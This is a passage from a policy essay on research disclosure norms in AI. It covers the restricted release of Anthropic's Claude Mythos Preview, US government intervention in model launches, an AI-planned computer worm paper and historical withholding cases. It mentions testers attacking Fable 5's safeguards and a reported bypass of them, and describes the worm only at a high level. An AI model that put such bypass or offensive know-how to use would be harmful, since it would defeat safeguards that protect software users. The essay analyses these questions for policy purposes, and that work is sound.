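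Google avoided this problem by announcing its claim and the numbers at once, which also gave its rivals a target. Project Zero is now trialing early notices without technical details, which could be a compromise. Anthropic could similarly have said in mid-November that a paper on lattices was coming and that it did not affect systems in use. This would have given rivals a hint, but only two weeks to use it.

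The review group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published when the papers came out, found that the attack did not break the new American standards, though the group expected the attack to improve. NPR reports that the group also encouraged systems that combine methods based on different mathematics and let engineers quickly replace any one of them. The group also asked AI labs to share what they had tried. This request matters because cryptographers trust a method largely because attempts to break it have failed. A hundred failed attacks on a standard by the most capable models would be valuable evidence, but a lab has little reason to write them up.

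Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack encryption, because nothing else would make encryption trustworthy. NPR discloses that Anthropic helps fund it, but its report is based partly on three independent researchers who had reviewed the attack.

NPR called the earlier fears unfounded, but officials soon raised another concern. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that American officials urged a faster switch to new methods that week because of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber security agency said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work on lattices.

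This is the harder case that Anthropic raised in July. The people who run banks and websites must decide how much to spend on replacing their encryption, but they cannot check how serious the unpublished discoveries are. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle help by letting them verify the resources an attack requires without learning how to carry it out. The proof would also give attackers a more precise target than a general warning does.

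### The choices behind the AI worm paper

In June 2026, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge reported that they had built a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that used a language model to plan its attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) discusses misuse before the introduction, and explains there that the researchers withheld the worm's code, the way it organized its reasoning and the tools it could use. They say they considered, for each detail, whether other researchers could still understand the threat without it.

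The team made some of these choices before it had anything to publish. It did not add features to help the worm hide, because it could demonstrate the danger without them. This fits the view of many guests at the 2019 dinner that harm is easier to prevent early. Before releasing the paper, the team also consulted the University of Toronto and told several parts of the Canadian government about the threat. It plans to publish its test environment so that others can study defences without having the worm.

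Happe and Cito's survey suggests that few teams in this field are so careful. Guan and colleagues say they followed the computer security community's standards, and cite the USENIX Security conference's ethics rules as an example. That is some evidence that a conference can influence what authors do, though a team this worried might have done the same without rules.

Other researchers will find it hard to check the work for now. The team says it will let vetted researchers apply for the code, but when it released the paper, it was still setting up that process with the university, and peer review was not finished. The paper also reveals that such a worm is possible with a freely available model on a single graphics processor. By Gidney's reasoning, this may be the most useful thing an imitator could learn. The researchers could not have left it out, because it is also what defenders most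 need to know.

### A ladder of disclosure

Each of these teams invented most of its own procedure. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie proposed a standard procedure with four levels of disclosure. He wrote it for AI safety research, but it also fits the biology and quantum computing cases fairly well.

| Level | What the researchers release | Closest recent case |
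|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data and results | Oratomic's design |
| L1, public with redactions | Everything except the dangerous details, with a recorded reason | Google's circuits; the worm paper |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The protein data held by IBBIS |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the result and the reason for waiting, then the rest once the risk falls | None exactly |

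Anthropic's papers come closest to L3, but the company did not tell the public that its results existed until it was ready to release everything.

Navaie also says who should decide. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study and at least one outside expert. It would have to record:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely and how serious the harm is
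- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure applies
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

The committee's members would sign a public log that lists the level, the date and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a new committee would review it. At least half of the new committee's members would be people who had not taken part in the first decision. Navaie wants to stop researchers from using danger as an excuse for selective secrecy, a concern Brundage and colleagues raised in 2018.

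These rules would have improved some recent decisions. For example, Google would have had to say when it would reconsider hiding its circuits. But Navaie's list omits the question of whether someone could rebuild the material from what is already public, which is how Google's secrecy failed. A committee should consider this first, because restricting material that others can rebuild denies outsiders access and protects very little. The rules also let a company's internal safety team replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, except for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk or claims that justify using a system.

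Nobody has tried the procedure. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, which shows that people can apply the scores but not that a committee would make good decisions. Like Askell and colleagues, he expects labs to be reluctant to bear the costs of going first, and he suggests three ways around this:

- Conferences and journals could require the procedure for important safety claims.
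- Funders could reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for independent attempts to refute such claims.
- Regulators and government buyers could ask for it.

Journals look like the most promising place to start, since *Science* has already accepted controlled access once and researchers want to publish there. Journals would need a funded place to send the restricted material. Microsoft endowed IBBIS for this purpose, but the worm researchers had to start designing a vetting process after they had something to withhold. A permanent repository for dangerous code, with its own staff and funding, would spare the next team that work.

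## Did the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview set a norm?

Anthropic found the attack on HAWK with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April 2026 and given only to vetted organizations. Over the next seven months OpenAI and Google also launched models that only selected users could try at first. This looks like the start of a norm, though the other labs may not have been following Anthropic's example. OpenAI already had a programme for vetted users before Anthropic's announcement, and the US government began to intervene in such releases in June.

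### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic described only flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published only cryptographic hashes and promised the details once there was a fix.

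Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to over 40 more that build or maintain critical software. It offered them a combined total of up to $100 million worth of free use. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It intended to test those safeguards on a weaker model first.

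Anthropic also published a system card, a developer's account of what a model can do and how it behaved in tests. The company noted there that this was its first card for a model it was not making generally available. It added in a footnote that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had therefore restricted the model at its own discretion, and other labs had no written threshold to copy.

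In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

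On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to selected partners only.

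Anthropic later said that testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That work must have been well under way when the company wrote that nobody had good enough safeguards. An outsider reading the 2 June post would have expected the restriction to last much longer than it did. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, compared with nine months for the full GPT-2.

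### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after Anthropic. It was a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests, and only vetted defenders could use it. Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledged that some might attribute the move to "Anthropic envy", but also saw the emergence of a safer way to release dangerous models.

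The timing suggests that OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but OpenAI had started its programme for vetted users in February, and the ordinary GPT-5.4 was already on general sale. OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about how many people should get access. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes the company's plan as a dual track, with a widely available model that has strong safeguards and a more permissive one for defenders. An OpenAI executive said this would let organizations such as local water utilities use advanced tools.

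| Model | First users | Wider release | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organizations, from 7 April | None planned; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | Its skill at finding and exploiting flaws |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted defenders, from 14 April | Ordinary GPT-5.4 was already public | It refuses fewer security requests |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | About 20 partners, from 26 June | Cleared on 8 July | A government request |
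| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Selected security specialists, from 28 October | 10 November | Possible misuse, while Google tested safeguards |

Google's Carbon looks like the clearest case of another lab following Anthropic. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* attributes the restricted release to the risk that attackers could misuse a model that finds and tests software flaws. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* adds that Google planned to extend access through Fairwind, its programme for trusted partners, and was taking part in the American government's voluntary testing of models before release. The restriction lasted 13 days. Google said the first users had already used the model to find previously unknown flaws by the time Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reported the general release.

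### How the government came to approve releases

By spring 2026, support was growing in Washington for government checks on models before release. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug". In May, President Trump dropped a draft order hours before the signing ceremony, amid concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China.

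He signed a new version on 2 June. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to attack computers. The order expressly did not authorize a mandatory licence.

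Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It added that no company can make perfect safeguards, so withdrawing models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government soon relented. *U.S. Lifts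 Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would be available again on 1 July.

By then OpenAI was also waiting, because two White House offices had asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, or to allow only about 20. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

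Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the treatment of GPT-5.6 settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic in June. Conner (2026) also uses the phrase "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. In a longer piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licence, but that OpenAI had just watched the government take two of a competitor's products off the market and could hardly treat the next request as optional. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August and declined to publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether a lab may still share a model with a foreign government.

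Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration, but people with different politics read events the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the June order had made approval involuntary in practice. This fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI wanted an open launch and held back until officials agreed. It fits Carbon less clearly, because Google may have restricted that model without being asked.

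### Was anyone following Anthropic's example?

In April, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggested that if OpenAI's next major model had skills similar to Mythos's, its release would show whether other labs shared Anthropic's restraint. Officials compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Mythos, and OpenAI had planned to offer it to everyone. That plan is the best evidence against a norm of keeping such models from the public. But OpenAI thought the model needed strong safeguards and had spent weeks testing them, so the two companies may have disagreed only about when safeguards are good enough.

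Carbon is better evidence for a norm, though the June events make it hard to interpret. After Anthropic lost access to its own products for nearly three weeks, any lab had reason to start with a small group of defenders, regardless of what it thought its competitors expected. Google may also prefer gradual launches. Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google introduced the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and widened access on 13 October, the same 13-day interval.

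Anthropic's announcement did affect the other labs through the government. Conner traces the June order to it. The order's plan for early access by trusted partners also resembles Glasswing, although OpenAI was already using similar language in February. But officials may have been reacting more to the model's capabilities than to Anthropic's decision to restrict it. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April, officials would probably have intervened sooner.

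It is also unclear how much Anthropic meant to set a disclosure norm. In April it invited other AI companies to help "set the standards for the industry", and in June it said it wanted Glasswing to push institutions towards new "operating norms". In context, the June remark is mostly about how organizations find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic justified its decision by the harm Mythos Preview itself could do, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly as a symbolic gesture.

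Publicity is another possible motive. Willison, quoted in The Decoder, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be justified this time. A shortage of computing power might also lead a company to limit access, though the evidence for that here is thin. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens (roughly, fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5 at $10 and $50. Mythos Preview may therefore have been expensive to run for millions of people. But a company desperate for computing power would be unlikely to give away $100 million worth of it.

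The labs may have been following a different norm. In 2019 Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that the staged release of GPT-2 was not very useful in itself because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for future projects. The Decoder thinks it did, though in an unexpected way, as labs gave up on withholding models and learned to secure them before release by having testers attack them, adding safeguards and publishing system cards. This account may give GPT-2 too much credit, because companies that sell AI to the public need to release their models and want to avoid scandals anyway. But it describes the usual practice before April 2026 well. Mythos Preview was an exception, and Anthropic returned to the usual practice with Fable 5.

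Since then, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have become more alike. Both offer the public a model with safeguards and give vetted defenders a more permissive one. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The programme now looks more like the system OpenAI described in April than like the original Glasswing. OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic as much as the reverse. Or each may have arrived at this policy independently, since it lets a company sell its best model and still keep some control over the most dangerous uses.

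### How the case differed from GPT-2

Anthropic had far better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had samples of fluent text and descriptions of how someone might abuse them, while Anthropic had specific software flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed. In a test on Firefox flaws cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's previous model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. The outside security firms found that the model had rated many flaws as more severe than they were, but over 1,000 serious flaws in open-source software were confirmed.

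Far fewer people could have copied Mythos Preview than GPT-2, which two students replicated. In April 2026 only a few companies were close to building a model like Mythos, and Google was a Glasswing partner. A norm should be much easier to establish among so few companies, because each can watch the others and knows that its own choice matters.

But these companies were not far behind. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that Mythos Preview scored 93% on a standard programming test, when forecasters in early 2025 had expected the best models to reach 87% by about then. If progress was only slightly ahead of the trend, competitors would soon catch up. If the official view of GPT-5.6 is right, OpenAI caught up in under twelve weeks, less than the lower estimate of the delay for GPT-2. Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually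 Access GPT-5.6*, doubted that the two models were so similar, since repeating one of Mythos's discoveries is easier than matching everything it can do.

Defenders also had more to gain from early access than GPT-2's outside partners, who could study the model but could not make readers immune to fake news. A Glasswing partner that finds a flaw can remove it, but early access works only if people fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product fixed over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7. Anyone could buy that model, so defenders could do a lot without Mythos.

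### Who should get access?

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz defends Anthropic's decision by contrasting it with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, a general precaution taken because OpenAI did not know what the model might do. He argues that Anthropic did know what Mythos Preview could do, and that selling it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers previously unknown ways into nearly all the software on Earth. Anthropic's defence was that other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, even a few months' head start would help the people who maintain the most widely used software.

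OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally who may defend themselves is strongest for everyone outside the programme. By June, Glasswing covered about 200 organizations, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. A small hospital outside the programme depended on its suppliers being included. Anthropic could reply that fixing widely used software protects everyone who uses it, and it chose partners on that basis. For most of the organizations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

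Other critics worried more about where such restrictions would lead. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes this shift to innocuous decisions by labs and hurried reactions by governments. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that limits on release do not slow the training of new models, so the gap between what companies have and what the public can use will keep growing. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), from the risk analysis firm RANE, predicts that the government's limits will slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

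Mowshowitz accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks Anthropic was right in April, and he called the government's handling of GPT-5.6 about as bad as such a policy could be. Anthropic explained its decision publicly and gave evidence that others could check, while the government used a secret framework and a classified threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after the fact. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures. Just Security also wanted binding review, and thought the classified test was a sound basis for it. Secrecy also makes it harder to set norms, because a lab can't learn what others expect of it from a rule it isn't allowed to read.

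### Models that anyone can download

So far this practice has involved three American companies that run their models on computers they control or rent. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their models. *After Mythos*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, puts China seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and in June Curran estimated nine. On these figures, Chinese companies would match Mythos Preview between November 2026 and January 2027. Their earlier releases are therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a norm of restricting such models.

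Developers that publish weights would also find it harder to comply. Google could limit Carbon for 13 days and then sell it to everyone with safeguards in place. A developer that publishes weights cannot enforce safeguards afterwards. It could give defenders early access, but it would have to stop publishing the weights of its best models to restrict the most dangerous uses after that. Anthropic and OpenAI have never had to give up so much to follow their own policies.

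## When does a disclosure meant to set a norm do harm?

When a lab withholds something to set an example, the losses may fall mainly on other people. OpenAI's critics described most of these losses within weeks of the GPT-2 announcement in February 2019, and later events have tested several of their predictions.

### A loud warning about a mild model

Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI let a few journalists use the full model. EFF complained that academics did not get the same access, and that the press then ran headlines like "Brace for the robot apocalypse." OpenAI had published a list of possible abuses without estimating how likely or serious they were, so outsiders could not tell how worried to be.

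People who have heard one false alarm may ignore the next. Hugh Zhang, who argued in The Gradient for releasing GPT-2, pointed out that OpenAI's featured sample about unicorns mentioned their distinctive horn and then described them as having four horns. He thought none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. If researchers remember the GPT-2 warning as an overreaction to samples like this, a lab that later finds a real danger will have more trouble convincing them.

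OpenAI itself later used GPT-2 in roughly this way when its 2025 post on safety presented the staged release as an example of outsized caution. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes Miles Brundage's objection that the post seemed to set up a burden of proof under which anyone with a concern would look alarmist unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Brundage also recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution in 2019.

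The damage has limits. Some people suspected a publicity stunt when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but large software companies still took the warning seriously. GPT-2 may have led people to want more evidence before they believe a warning. This is hardest on someone who has a real danger to report but can't safely show the evidence.

Some people thought the fuss was useful. Eric Zelikman, who answered Zhang in The Gradient, said researchers should have these arguments over "lower-consequence examples" so that they have expectations in place for harder ones. He would have supported a delay of a set number of months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. Jeremy Howard, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, said the academics who saw nothing special in the model had missed the point. He had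 been warning about such models for a while, and the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed what one could do.

Both replies defend the attention OpenAI got, but it could have got that attention without overstating the danger. It could have said that GPT-2 was probably fairly harmless and that OpenAI was practising for models that would be harmful. Buck Shlegeris made that argument to Connor Leahy a few months later and persuaded him. This would have made a duller headline, but other labs would have had less reason to scoff.

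### Secrecy attracts imitators

Howard also thought that the hard part of inventing something is usually showing that it can be done, and OpenAI's announcement had already shown that. He estimated that 80 graphics processors could train a copy of GPT-2 in a month for around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Zelikman expected a copy within a few months and thought some group might make one just to spite OpenAI. The two Brown students don't seem to have acted out of spite, though Leahy admitted that the secrecy had made copying GPT-2 seem cool.

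Full publication, like conspicuous withholding, reveals that something can be done, but it also releases the work itself. Conspicuous withholding is therefore worse only if it attracts dangerous people who would otherwise have taken no interest. The known imitators of GPT-2 and of Google's hidden quantum circuit were students, companies and academics. The attention shortened the delay that secrecy was meant to create, but there is no sign that it created new attackers.

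A journal can avoid the problem by rejecting a paper quietly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which draws on two workshops held with Partnership on AI, argues that a rejected paper will probably get little attention, whereas publication in a respected journal brings a risky paper readers and press coverage and makes it seem legitimate. The institute also doubts its own worry about a "black market" for rejected work, because researchers need publications their employers will recognize.

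A quiet rejection sets no example, however. Anyone who withholds a result to influence others has to accept some publicity, and trying to delay it can backfire, as the rumours before Anthropic's lattice papers showed. The Montreal institute suggests a partial solution: keep a record of papers rejected as too risky, with figures such as their subfield and the authors' institutions. A conference could publish the totals every year, so that other researchers would learn how often their colleagues hold work back without learning which ideas to pursue. The institute also proposes a public list of every rejected paper, with the reasons, to expose bias. For dangerous work, that list would show readers which ideas to pursue.

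### The wrong people go without

A cost of $100,000, Howard's estimate, would stop a small charity or a university group, but not a government that wanted to swing a foreign election, which he considered the most likely serious abuse. The only practical defence he could see was using similar models to detect and answer disinformation, and he thought this would work better if many people could take part. Zelikman, although he defended OpenAI, conceded that some of those with the most to gain from abusing GPT-2 could afford to build their own. The Grover team had to build a generator before it could study how to detect generated text.

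EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model, and Zelikman wanted non-profit institutions to have it under contract for specific research. So people on both sides of the dispute could have accepted a norm of withholding models from the public but sharing them with researchers. It is less clear that companies would keep sharing them with researchers.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked what 13 AI companies disclose about their main models. Five said they give outside researchers credits to use their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they grant outsiders special access and roughly how many have it. Other companies may share more than they report, but an academic who wants access can't easily find out who has received it or on what terms.

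More broadly, developers are moving towards releasing models that people can use but not inspect. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarizes Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that an API was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 and that most developers kept their training code private. Outside teams therefore struggle to reproduce results or test a system under conditions its developer didn't choose.

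How much a restriction hurts defenders depends on who they are. A few hundred organizations maintain much of the world's most important software, so Anthropic could give many of them Mythos Preview and keep it from everyone else. In 2019, the people who might have defended the public against machine-written propaganda included journalists, moderators, teachers and students, and no lab could have vetted them all. The Montreal institute adds that strict publication norms may do the most harm to new researchers in countries with little AI research, who are less likely to know the norms.

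### Safety and competition in the same sentence

The Montreal institute also warned in 2020 that talk of responsible release could become a loophole. For example, a publisher with ties to a company's backers could suppress a paper that exposes a risk in the company's commercial model. The publisher could call this an "alternative release strategy" and avoid accusations of censorship.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a 98-page technical report on GPT-4. It omitted the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training method and how the company assembled its data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

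Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was franker about which of the two reasons mattered more. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected this to change as models became more powerful, and said OpenAI had been flatly wrong to favour open sharing in its early years. Some people suspected a third motive, which was to avoid lawsuits over training on copyrighted text. Sutskever said training data was technology, and OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not answer when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in that data.

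Ben Schmidt, of the software company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people could not judge where GPT-4 was safe to use unless they knew its training data. William Falcon, who runs another AI software company, said OpenAI had every right as a business to keep its secrets but was setting a "bad precedent". Jess Whittlestone, who had analyzed the GPT-2 dispute four years earlier, thought OpenAI had good reasons, but she objected to a company making such decisions alone and wanted independent bodies to examine them.

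Google DeepMind seems to have become more secretive while mentioning safety less. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the start of a *Financial Times* report based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind research scientists. They described tougher vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its model, Gemini, look bad. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 paper on transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models.

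Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the researchers' claim that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether. DeepMind replied, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, that the new process tells researchers early what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The critical account comes from a handful of people, some of whom had left DeepMind, but a company that depends on selling Gemini would have obvious reasons to behave as they described.

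### What the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists 100 kinds of information and gives a company one point for each kind it discloses. The latest edition, the third, is from December 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | Researchers, from public sources | The companies | 7 companies; researchers for the other 6 |

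The fall from 58 to 41 and the rise before it both overstate the change. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from companies answering the researchers' questions directly. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, revised or recombined others to make 36, and wrote 55 new ones. They also made several tests harder to pass and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points.

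Some of the decline is real. AI21, which had followed OpenAI's release schedule in 2019, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies invited in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% of those invited in 2025. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

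The disclosures recorded in the Index do not fit the idea that companies keep secrets mainly for safety. If they did, they would hide whatever a malicious person could use and publish what they know about risks. Instead, companies disclose least about their training data, their computing and how people use their models. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mostly to businesses, reported the energy and water used in their final training run, though it is hard to see how anyone could misuse those figures. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the model.

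Wan and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations for companies' secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, some firms may regard their computing as a competitive advantage, and disclosing a risk could help someone sue. But companies can still be open despite these pressures. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The researchers conclude that how much a company discloses depends a lot on its own choices.

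Safety may have been a reason for some omissions. A detailed training method would help competitors, but also anyone trying to build a dangerous model without safeguards. Still, competition and legal risk would probably have produced most of this secrecy even if nobody had tried to set a norm of caution that companies could use as an excuse. Sutskever put competition first, DeepMind's researchers described commercial motives, and even Falcon, a critic, accepted that a business may keep its secrets.

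Large private labs now publish less about their main models, as EFF feared in 2019, but GPT-2 was probably a minor cause. It more likely helped make safety a respectable second reason, alongside competition, for publishing less, which makes it harder to tell when a lab's appeal to safety is sincere.

### A toxin that doctors could already treat

A withheld result can also turn out to be less dangerous than its discoverers believed, and secrecy may then delay finding the mistake. In October 2013, scientists at California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found a botulinum toxin in a case of infant botulism that they considered the first new type in about 40 years. They called it type H. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat botulism with antitoxins that work against particular types. The available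 antitoxins seemed not to work on this one.

The researchers consulted several American government agencies and left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their papers, intending to publish it once a treatment existed. Most people would have found this reasonable, because the stated danger was specific, officials had heard the case for secrecy, and the restriction had a condition for ending it.

The main premise was wrong. In 2015, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralized the toxin. By then, other researchers had studied the sequence and come to regard the toxin as a hybrid of known types. For well over a year, emergency planners had reason to think the toxin had no remedy.

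It is unclear how much of that delay the secrecy caused. Outside experts would have seen from the sequence that the toxin resembled known ones, a strong hint about which antitoxin to try. But testing the antitoxin required a sample of the toxin, which publishing the sequence would not have supplied. A second qualified laboratory with a sample could have checked the claim without the sequence being made public. The case is therefore a better argument for early independent testing than for full publication.

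EFF had made a similar complaint about GPT-2, saying that OpenAI's secrecy kept independent researchers from studying the risks it warned about. Outsiders who can't examine a result can't show that it is safe, so a mistaken warning may go uncorrected for as long as the restriction lasts. Meanwhile, other labs may copy the precaution because of a danger that nobody has confirmed.

### Telling sincerity from self-interest

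Other labs learn different lessons from a decision depending on whether they think caution or commercial interest motivated it. Four signs can help outsiders judge the motive, and the table applies them to the cases above.

| | Stated reasons | End date or condition | Outside review | Cost to whoever withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A list of abuses; fuller reports later | None at first, only a promise to revisit the plan in six months | Four research partners, after the announcement | Ridicule from researchers, but also publicity |
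| GPT-4 report, 2023 | One sentence naming competition and safety | None | Promised | Criticism, but it protected a product |
| DeepMind papers, reported 2025 | Little explained in public | Six months for some papers | Staff only, as far as the researchers described | Its researchers lost credit; the company kept its lead |
| Type H toxin, 2013 | No antitoxin seemed to work | Until a treatment existed | Government agencies, before publication | Less credit from a paper others could not fully check |

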